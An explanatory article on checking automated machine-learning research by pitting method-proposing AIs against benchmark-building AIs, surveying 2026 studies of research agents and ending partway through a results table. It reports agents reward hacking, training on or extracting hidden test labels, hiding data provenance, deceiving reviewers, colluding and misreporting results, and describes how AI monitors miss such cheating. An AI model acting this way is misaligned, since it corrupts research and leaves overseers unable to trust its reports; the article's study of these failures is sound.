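# Pitting method-proposing AIs against benchmark-building AIs to check automated research

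## The two roles, and why automated research might need them

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results with little or no human direction. In machine learning, where programs learn a task from examples, research agents now invent techniques, test them and write up how much they improve on existing ones. One proposal for checking those write-ups is to have a second group of AIs challenge the first. A method proposer presents a new technique and claims that it beats existing ones, and a benchmark builder creates tests and comparisons that could show the claim is false.

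One reason to give this job to machines is the volume of research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic, access to the literature and a standing instruction to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months. Reviewers were already short of time. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* that submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026.

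Other samples of agents' work look worse than the Purdue one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by research agents, cites an earlier count of 114 integrity failures. In most of them, the agents claimed work they never did or reported numbers that contradicted their own records.

### How a machine-learning claim is made

Suppose an agent reports that its new training loss raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. A training loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are on the examples it learns from, and training adjusts the model to make that number small. A different loss penalizes different mistakes, so it produces a different model. The new loss is the agent's method. It is compared against a baseline, an existing or simpler method, which here is the same model trained with the old loss and has 80% accuracy.

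Both percentages come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In this example, the tasks are photographs to sort into categories, and the score is the share a model gets right. The model is scored on a held-out test, which is data kept from the method during development and used only for scoring. Otherwise, a model could memorize the answers and score perfectly without learning anything useful. The reported gain of ten percentage points is the difference between the two scores.

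A ten-point difference can be attributed to the loss only if the two runs differed in nothing else. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve the algorithms in existing code repositories, applies a strict version of this rule. For tasks that involve training, the original code and the agent's version each run for twelve hours on the same hardware and are scored by the same evaluator. Only the source code differs, so any improvement must come from the agent's changes.

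Ellington and colleagues distinguish three comparisons that a new method needs, and even a perfectly matched baseline provides only one of them. An ablation removes a component to see whether it helped. A simple-baseline comparison tests whether a simpler kind of model does as well, and a state-of-the-art comparison tests the method against the best existing models of similar complexity. The agent's 80% baseline is in effect an ablation, since it removes the new loss and keeps the rest. It doesn't show whether a much simpler model also reaches 90%, or whether a published rival already reaches 92%.

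An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that benchmarks have reliably ranked models, but that absolute scores seldom carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, mostly did better on the far larger ImageNet too. The main ImageNet-era designs even kept their order on a dataset that researchers had made as unlike ImageNet as they could. So readers should hope to learn from the agent's report only that the new loss beats the old one, not how large the gain would be on another dataset. The essay makes this case less confidently for today's language models, which learn from huge crawls of the web, because a worse model can outrank a better one if it happened to see more material resembling the test.

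### Three ways the gain could be false

The baseline may be weak. Perhaps the agent tried fifty settings of the new loss but ran the old one only once, with the code's default settings. With the same fifty tries, the old loss might reach 87%. This can happen without any cheating, and the 90% is still a real result.

The test may be faulty. If most of the boats in the collection appear against blue water, a model can label boats correctly by looking for blue. This is a dataset artifact, an accidental pattern that lets a model score well without the intended skill. The training photographs may also include near-copies of the test photographs. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the method before it is scored. Even a test without these flaws may have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example,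 a high score on tidy catalogue photographs may be weak evidence that a model can recognize objects in a street.

Or the agent may have engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. For example, an agent could edit the scoring script or train on test labels it found on the disk. Yang, Li and Li (2026) list such failures in *ARIS*, drawing on their own debugging and on users' reports about their open-source system for autonomous research. The list includes reference answers that a model had made up, scores divided by a quantity taken from the model's own predictions, and "phantom results", which are numbers in the write-up that match no output file.

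A benchmark builder can address the first two problems by tuning a better baseline or collecting better photographs. Building things helps much less against a manipulated score, so the arrangement also needs a referee to do the measuring instead of the agent that makes the claim.

### One round of the contest

The proposal has no standard specification. In the simplest workable version, the proposer first submits its code, its training recipe, the computing budget it used and its claim (80% to 90% on the photograph benchmark), and cannot change any of them afterward.

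After reading the submission, the builder tunes the old loss within the same computing budget and assembles a new test set of photographs from another source. Before handing these in, it checks the test's difficulty by trying it on a few solvers, which are models that attempt a benchmark's tasks. A test that every solver passes, or that every solver fails, could not tell the two losses apart.

The referee, a program or a third party that neither side controls, then runs everything on the same machines and keeps the test answers to itself. With invented figures, its results might look like this:

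| | Original test | Builder's fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss, as the proposer ran it | 80% | 74% |
| Old loss, after the builder's tuning | 87% | 82% |
| New loss | 90% | 84% |

The new loss still wins, as claimed, but by only three points on the original photographs and two on the fresh ones. A cautious referee would credit the proposer with two points and the builder with the eight it removed. Unless the referee also deducts those eight from the proposer's score, the proposer may as well exaggerate every time. With that deduction, it would have done better to tune the old loss itself and claim three points from the start. The main attraction of the idea is probably that the threat of a refutation should improve what proposers submit, even in rounds where the builder finds nothing.

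The same reward also gives the builder a bad incentive. It is rewarded for making methods look worse, and mislabelled photographs do that just as effectively as correctly labelled ones. The builder therefore needs a check from outside the contest, usually a ground-truth anchor, which is a fixed set of human or objectively checked judgements used to score an AI evaluator. For example, the referee might give the builder old claims that people have already settled and deduct credit whenever it "refutes" a sound one.

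The contest can fail even with a competent AI in each role. The two sides can collude, with or without an explicit agreement, by letting bad results pass because both gain from it. For instance, a builder rewarded for the number of rounds completed has little reason to be thorough. The contest can also stall, meaning that both sides keep working but produce no new knowledge about which methods are better.

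### The human precedent

People have organized research around an outside examiner before. In the mid-1980s, US funders were wary of AI because its results had fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, thought stricter evaluation would win them back. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts that Wayne had the National Institute of Standards and Technology create and curate shared speech datasets, and graded the programme by how well systems recognized the speech in them. One early dataset, TIMIT, contained 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, already split into training and test sets.

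The approach became known as the common task method. Everyone works on the same task with the same public training data, and a separate body holds back the test data and scores every entry automatically. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, whom the chapter quotes, called the result "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church also said that, as a side effect, researchers who had objected to two tests a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". Having a trusted score to improve sped up the work, but it also meant that any flaw in the score would misdirect everyone's efforts.

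The Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, partly addressed this problem. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, ran the public leaderboard on half of them and picked the winner on the other half. A referee between two AIs could likewise show the proposer one set of scores and decide the round on another.

The standards institute set its task in advance and had no stake in whether any particular system failed, whereas a benchmark builder sees the method first and designs a benchmark to make it fail. This should make the builder better at finding weaknesses, but it also makes the builder a poor judge of whether it has found one.

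The adversarial element also has technical precedents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces contests between learning systems back to generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014. In these, one network produces fake images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves because the other does. Another precedent is debate between AIs, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose errors the judge would have missed.

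### Which parts have been tried

Researchers have tested several parts of this arrangement, but there appears to be no published test of the whole, in which AI proposers make machine-learning claims and AI builders earn credit for refuting them. The survey by Zong and colleagues describes many pairings, including attackers with defenders and task generators with solvers, but does not include this one.

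On the builder's side, Ellington and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 5 write baselines for 36 prediction tasks from journal papers. On 12 of them, the typical attempt matched or beat the published deep-learning model. Building whole benchmarks has gone less well. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that without detailed human direction, an agent built benchmarks close to saturation, where leading systems score too similarly, usually near the maximum, for a benchmark to tell them apart. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together.

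Yang and colleagues also set two AIs against each other. One model does the research, and a second reads the files directly and demands revisions, but doesn't build benchmarks. The reviewer preferably comes from another company's model family, because models from the same family may share blind spots. By default, the cycle of review and revision ends once the work scores above 6 out of 10 with all critical points settled, or after four rounds. Yang and colleagues warn that the researching model will try to deceive the reviewer to raise its score quickly, so they added a three-stage audit of code, claims and manuscript.

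The nearest thing to a full contest comes from a different field. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, used one language model in two roles. In the first it wrote short programs for packing and routing problems, such as choosing a bin for each item as it arrives. In the second it wrote programs that generate hard instances of those problems. The payoff was the gap between the result and a reference value:

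gap = (result − reference) / reference

A packing rule that uses 11 bins when 10 would be enough has a gap of 10%. The solving side tried to make the average gap small, and the generating side tried to make it large. Both sides kept all their earlier programs, and each new program had to do well against a weighted mixture of the opponent's whole collection. In one round, a generator produced sequences of items that seemed easy to pack at first but later left the bins full of awkward spaces. The next packing rule gave up some tight early fits to stay flexible for later items.

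The contest improved results on public test problems that neither side had written. On a hard packing set with items arriving in order of size, the same search method with a fixed supply of practice problems ended with a gap of 40.02%, no better than a classical rule of thumb. The contest reduced the gap to 12.45%. It also did better on the kind of problem that the fixed-supply search had practised on, with a gap of 1.20% against 1.56%. Memory of the opponent's earlier programs seems to have helped. When Ke and colleagues let each side respond only to its opponent's latest program, the results were better than with the fixed supply but worse than with the full version.

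That is encouraging for the general idea, but the experiment leaves out most of what makes research claims hard to check. The programs reported nothing about themselves, so there was no score to manipulate. The generators could produce only well-formed problems, so errors like the mislabelled photographs could not arise. Most importantly, other software could supply a reference value, sometimes the exact optimum and sometimes a bound or a good approximation, whereas no such software exists for the true worth of a new training loss.

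A benchmark that gets harder also helped in mathematical proof, which has a reliable checker too. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code to get better at proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. One population trained on a benchmark that grew harder as the agents improved, and its best member solved 45.1% of a fixed held-out set, up from 12.7% at the start. The two agents tested from a population that trained on 76 unchanging problems solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the same set. The comparison favors the changing benchmark a little, because more agents from that population were tested and 45.1% is the best of their results.

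## How research agents get results, and how their scores mislead

A method proposer works in a loop. It thinks of a change, writes the code, trains a model, reads the score and decides what to try next. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, document this loop closely. The agents did alignment research, work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In both studies, they outscored the human researchers' methods, and some agents cheated.

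### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels a set of training examples and gets some of them wrong. The task is to train a stronger model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes. This stands in for a future problem in which people have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. On the main dataset, each example was a pair of chatbot replies, and the label was meant to mark the one people preferred. The weak teacher had about half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the strong student had four billion.

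The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's own accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. If the student is 75%, training has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. If the student equals the teacher, the PGR is 0.

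Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. On the invented scale above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace, but could read the others' findings on a shared forum and copy their code. None of them had the correct labels, but each could send its predictions to a separate server as often as it liked and get back the PGR. The agents improved faster and reached a higher PGR when Wen and colleagues started each one on a different line of research. Agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few approaches. Prescribing a sequence of steps (propose, plan, test, train, analyze) gave worse results than prescribing none,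 because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea in a small experiment.

Some of the resulting methods are simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It finds a signal inside the strong model that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones, gives more weight to the weak labels that agree with that signal, and then adjusts the student until the order of the replies doesn't change its judgment.

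The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 probably overstates how much better the agents are at research. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could check their score as often as they liked over 800 hours. A good benchmark builder would ask what the same two people would have scored under those conditions, which nobody knows. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited scoring also turned their test set into what is essentially a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods instead of for judging the winner.

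They therefore moved two of the ideas to the math and coding datasets, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on math but failed on code because the untrained strong model's guesses, which it relied on, weren't good enough there. An idea with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models showed no clear gain at production scale. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects its implementation was at fault, since it tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences.

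The agents also cheated. They found dataset artifacts in the math and coding sets that revealed many of the labels. They picked lucky training runs and built on them. They extracted some hidden test labels from the scoring server's replies. On the coding set they also ran the programs to see which ones worked, which is a sensible way to check code but makes the weak teacher irrelevant. None of the researchers had predicted any of this. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found other ways to cheat. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

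Wen and colleagues had held back a set of harder or different problems for each dataset to catch methods that had learned something too narrow. On math and coding, some methods that exploited the artifacts did well on these problems too, presumably because the harder problems carried the same artifacts. This is the most awkward finding for anyone designing the benchmark-building AI, because a builder that collects fresh test data the same way as the original data could easily repeat the mistake.

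### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, closed several of these loopholes. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models. Four concern honesty: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. Jailbreaks are attacks that disguise a harmful request, and prompt injections are attacks that hide instructions in material the model is processing. The rest are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and reward hacking. All ten have public benchmarks, although people disagree about how much of alignment a benchmark can measure.

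Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose an idea and wrote it up as a short paper without results. The system froze the paper so the agent couldn't change its explanation afterward. A monitoring model then compared the paper with the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The agent could train the model only after its method was approved, and training ran for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent never saw the test questions.

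The score was again a share of a gap, but this time the top of the scale was perfection:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

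For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark kept secret from the agents. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark to choose among the top methods, so they needed a separate test for the final evaluation. For that they used Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior in another through conversation and a judge model scores the worst behavior that results. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using a broad set of benchmarks seems to have been essential, because gains from optimizing a single benchmark did not carry over.

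Some held-out benchmarks were closer than others to the benchmarks that the agents optimized. For hallucination, the held-out benchmark was a different dataset, whereas for power seeking it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing. Also, beating an untrained model shows only that a method has some effect, not that it works better than methods already in the literature.

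The comparison with human researchers was a harder test. Twenty-eight safety researchers, each with at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the failures, spent up to eight hours apiece and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans submitted once and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues make both points and treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment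 Failures* (2026), is also worded more carefully. It does not use "reliably" in its title, and it describes the human ideas as "one-shot" in its abstract.

A different experiment gives more direct evidence on whether the agents needed human ideas. In 30 new runs, the agents each started from one of the researchers' ideas, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two groups ended up with similar scores.

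The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is weaker than it sounds. The evaluator rejected a method only if its margin of error on a test of knowledge, math or following instructions lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues report this in an appendix and say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that nothing changed. A benchmark builder could easily expose this weakness by asking more questions.

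In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. With about 2,400 training examples, it raised that version's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was optimizing for the same audit, the 65% is not a held-out result.

Cheating was much rarer than the earlier study might suggest. Chen and colleagues had a monitoring model read the record of every run and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent tried to resubmit an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

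### How often the results mislead

Other researchers have found far higher rates. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one GPU to raise a base model's score on a benchmark. A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The agent could use almost any data from the web, but not the benchmark's test questions, and it could not swap in another model.

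The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, trained by their makers to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%. Rank and colleagues also gave the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training, and they averaged 18.1%. Worked examples alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the best agent's gain, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format.

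A language model that read the agents' code flagged 23 cases, across five agents, in which test material had leaked into the training data. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Others presented copied questions as synthetic examples, wrote training data aimed at the specific questions their model had failed, or used a public dataset that already contained benchmark problems. In one case an agent gave up on training, submitted the official model, and acknowledged this in a note in its code. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so these cases do not inflate the averages.

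It is hard to infer intent from such cases. The test questions for one benchmark sit online in a folder named "train", and one agent repeatedly trained on them, apparently without realizing what they were. Opus 4.6 renamed functions in a way that hid where the problems had come from. It also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit, which may be right, although Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags.

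PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can raise a given score, while *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can produce a whole piece of research. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and wrote down what a good follow-up would have to show. Nine agents attempted all 15, starting from the original paper, code and data, with no time limit. A model then graded whether each of the 135 resulting papers was free of fabrication and unverifiable claims, was complete, and met the scientist's standard. The agents knew all three conditions in advance.

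No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity, the count that *Beyond fabrication* cites. The description did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not done in 68 (many papers had more than one of these faults). Fifteen papers misreported baseline results. The grading was strict, since a paper failed a condition if it failed a single item, but when the threshold was relaxed to 90% of the items, six of the nine agents still had no paper that passed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra was the clear exception, passing on 11 of its 15 papers.

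Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. One agent planned a set of experiments, left four out of the launch script, and then built its completeness check from the same script. The check reported that 41 out of 41 runs had finished, and the agent kept relying on it.

Errors of this kind suggest that "integrity failure" covers a good deal besides lying. *Beyond fabrication* looked more closely at the same papers, tracing a sample of reported numbers back to the agents' files, and found 53 that the right source did not support. Of these, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a single run's result given as an average, or the baseline's score given as the new method's. The other six were not in the files. The original grading had also found almost no hard-coded results. A typical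 failure was a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320.

The total of 114 also depends on the grader. On a sample of 30 papers, the original judge passed six on integrity, while a second AI judge from a different company passed 12. A less strict judge might well have reached a lower total. But the agent's motives matter little to a reader who wants to know whether a method works, because a baseline's number in the new method's column is a false result whether or not it was put there deliberately.

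Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents can come up with new research ideas. In its InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human paper's gain, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at equal training time. Fable 5's method achieved none of the gain.

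Neither write-up made this clear. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and their own records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. This evidence covers only one research problem and two agents. Newer models have scored higher on the problem but still fell short of the human paper, which they had probably seen in training.

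These studies found problems at very different rates, from 2.4% of methods to 84% of papers. Much of the difference must come from what they counted. Chen and colleagues counted confirmed cheating, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between the paper and the work. But some set-ups also gave the agents much more room for error than others. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agent wrote its paper before there were any results and a separate program did the scoring, so the agent had no numbers of its own to misreport. The agents in *Into the Unknown* ran the experiments, picked the numbers and wrote them up. If this explanation is right, having a separate program do the scoring is the easiest way to improve automated research.

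The differences between the two kinds of study also help explain why the same generation of agents can look very good at one task and poor at another. In the weak-to-strong study, a training run took less than two hours and a score was always available. In InnovationEval, the experiments were expensive and the existing baseline was already strong. Agents do well when they can try hundreds of things against a quick score, but those are also the conditions in which they will most thoroughly find and exploit a flaw in the score.

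### Why training may favor chasing the score

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Training reinforces a high score whether the agent earned it or fooled the grader. If fooling the grader is easier than doing the task well, the agent will stumble on it sooner and training will strengthen it. Li and colleagues point out that the automatic graders used to evaluate research agents are also used to train them, so an unnoticed trick corrupts the next round of training. The habit could also carry over to new tasks if the agent has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a research agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or overfit the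 held-out data.

It is hard to judge from the agents' behavior how strong this pressure is. Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly ruled it out, but the PostTrainBench agents broke rules they had restated in their own notes. One of them correctly noted early on that it was not allowed to use a certain service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training attempts, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. If so, the agent forgot the rule, and better training incentives would not have prevented the violation.

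### Whether AI checkers notice

Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether other AIs can catch research agents that cheat. It has 169 transcripts of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks, all of which contain reward hacking. In 41 of them, the agent cheated unprompted. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert the cheating into an honest transcript and adjust the later output to match. A typical transcript is over a million characters long and has 264 commands. A monitor has to read all of it and name the one command that contains the cheating.

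The score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the flagged commands that really were offending, and recall is the share of the offending commands that the monitor flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a transcript has one bad command, and the monitor flags it along with a harmless one. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged 64.88. A monitor could get that average by raising one false alarm with most of its correct finds, or by answering perfectly on about two-thirds of the transcripts and getting nothing right on the rest. Either would be a poor basis for deciding which results to publish.

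HackBench may still overstate how well monitors detect cheating. Li and colleagues used a language model to search for the natural cases, so the collection leaves out cheating too subtle for that model to find. And because every transcript contains cheating, the score doesn't measure how often a monitor would wrongly accuse an honest agent. But the test is also unusually hard, because monitors have to do more than say whether a transcript looks suspicious. Chen and colleagues' monitor only had to do that easier task, but their 2.4% is probably still a minimum.

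Better-organized records seem to help auditors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves a checkpoint at every step, with the code, data and reasoning behind each result. They planted errors in these records, and an AI auditor with full access to the records scored an F1 of 96.5%. The auditors also exposed a real case in which the system had accessed test data while developing a model. The researchers traced the problem to a particular round, returned to an earlier checkpoint and reran the affected work. Better records can't explain the whole gap between 65 and 96.5, because finding planted errors in claims is a different task from finding a hidden command in a raw transcript. Still, a referee could reasonably require such records from any proposer.

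Even a short, focused check can go wrong if the checker only reads. In *Beyond fabrication*, a language model was given each reported number with the best-matching entries from the agent's files, and it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. A simple program that compared the wording around each number with the files accepted only seven, but it failed to confirm about half of the numbers that were fine. Combining the two worked best. On claims kept out of all tuning, they agreed on 52 numbers, of which 51 were sound.

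The broadest evidence on AI checkers comes from an experiment with a research community made up of AI agents. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a preprint on the experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of the studies trained or examined language models small enough for a checker to repeat the experiments.

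The journal's referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. The referees couldn't tell disclosing it from hiding it. Agents did much better when they read the code. During a pause in refereeing, the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a gap between code and claim in each. In one, the program meant to verify the answers was looking them up in the answer key. Another agent audited its own submission, discovered leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

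In the most useful experiment for a benchmark builder, a guest editor took 276 objections from referees, wrote a script to test each one, and ran it on the study's data. The study's headline conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 objections that the referees had called major and by 24 of the 120 minor ones. A major objection from an AI referee was therefore right about the headline roughly half the time, which makes it well worth testing but not nearly reliable enough to justify rejecting a paper. A builder rewarded for objections alone would be wrong about half the time.

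Maier's summary also suggests that agents are currently better suited to the builder's role than to the proposer's. In continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones, 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of human papers. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor positive results, so the comparison is biased against the agents. But most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a fix, and diagnosis is most of a builder's work.

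Running the code also misses some errors. Of 552 abstracts in which the agents reported finding no effect, 68% treated the lack of a significant result as proof that the effect didn't exist. The conclusion of such a study can be wrong even when its numbers are reproducible. Running the code can also miss an unfair comparison. If a proposer has barely tuned the baseline, a checker that reruns both scripts will get the same two scores and confirm the gain.

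## Stronger baselines: how claimed gains disappear

To catch a barely tuned baseline, someone has to get the old method working as well as it can and repeat the comparison. Researchers have done this by hand in several fields, usually years after the original papers came out. In 2026, a language model did a version of this for 36 published studies.

### How a gain can appear from nothing

Most training methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody must choose. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Tuning means trying different settings and keeping those that score best on validation data. In the photograph example, seven of the ten points the agent claimed came from comparing the new loss at a near-best setting with the old loss at an arbitrary one.

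Repeated runs can create a gain even when the settings never change. Training involves chance, such as the random numbers a model starts from, so two identical runs score slightly differently. Suppose the old and new losses are equally good. Both average 87%, and their scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of half a point. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of several runs will on average be

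expected best = average + c × standard deviation

Here c depends only on the number of runs. It is about 1.16 for five runs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The best of 20 runs therefore averages 87 + 1.87 × 0.5, or about 87.9%. An agent that compares the best of 20 runs of the new loss with a single run of the old one will typically claim a gain of 0.9 points, even though the new loss is no better. If someone reruns the winner with new random numbers, the gain disappears.

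Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, trained the same image classifier 20 times with identical settings. Its error on ImageNet ranged from about 22.4% to 23.0%, with a median near 22.7%, so the luckiest run looked about 0.3 points better than a typical one. To keep a lucky run from setting the target scores for their own benchmark, they reran the best settings 20 times and used the median.

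Giving both methods the same number of tries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW, a popular training algorithm, over a narrow range of settings and over a wide range that contained the narrow one. Both ranges looked reasonable in advance. With 20 tries each, the ImageNet error on one model was 23.3% for the narrow range and 24.3% for the wide one. On another model, it was 22.0% and 23.6%. A proposer could therefore give both methods the same number of tries and still handicap the old one by a percentage point or more by tuning it over a wider range.

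A claim of faster training can go wrong in a similar way. Researchers who want the lowest error usually train for a generous time. Dahl and colleagues cut one training schedule from 233,333 steps to 186,666 and got nearly the same error. Someone who compared a new algorithm on the short schedule with an old one on the long schedule could report a 20% saving that had nothing to do with the algorithm.

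This can happen without bad faith. Researchers who introduce a technique usually also choose what to compare it with, and Dahl and colleagues point out that the least careful experiments take the fewest resources and tend to produce the most impressive results. A research agent rewarded for gains has the same incentive, and it can run far more experiments.

### Retuning the old methods

Deep metric learning trains a network to place images of the same thing close together, so that a search with one image finds others like it. Much of the research proposes new loss functions, as in the photograph example. By 2020, papers often claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many of these comparisons were unfair.

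One widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer network than the methods it was compared against. Before any metric-learning training, that network already found a correct nearest match for 43.5% of car images, compared with 33.9% for the older one. The code for a 2019 paper contained a trick that raised its score by two points, which the paper never mentioned. The scores reported for older loss functions were also implausibly low. Some of these scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set an important hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the older losses themselves.

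Musgrave and colleagues then gave 13 losses the same network and the same image processing. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automated search on data separate from the test, ran the best settings ten times and reported the average. These are some of the results, as the percentage of test images whose nearest match was correct:

| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
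| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

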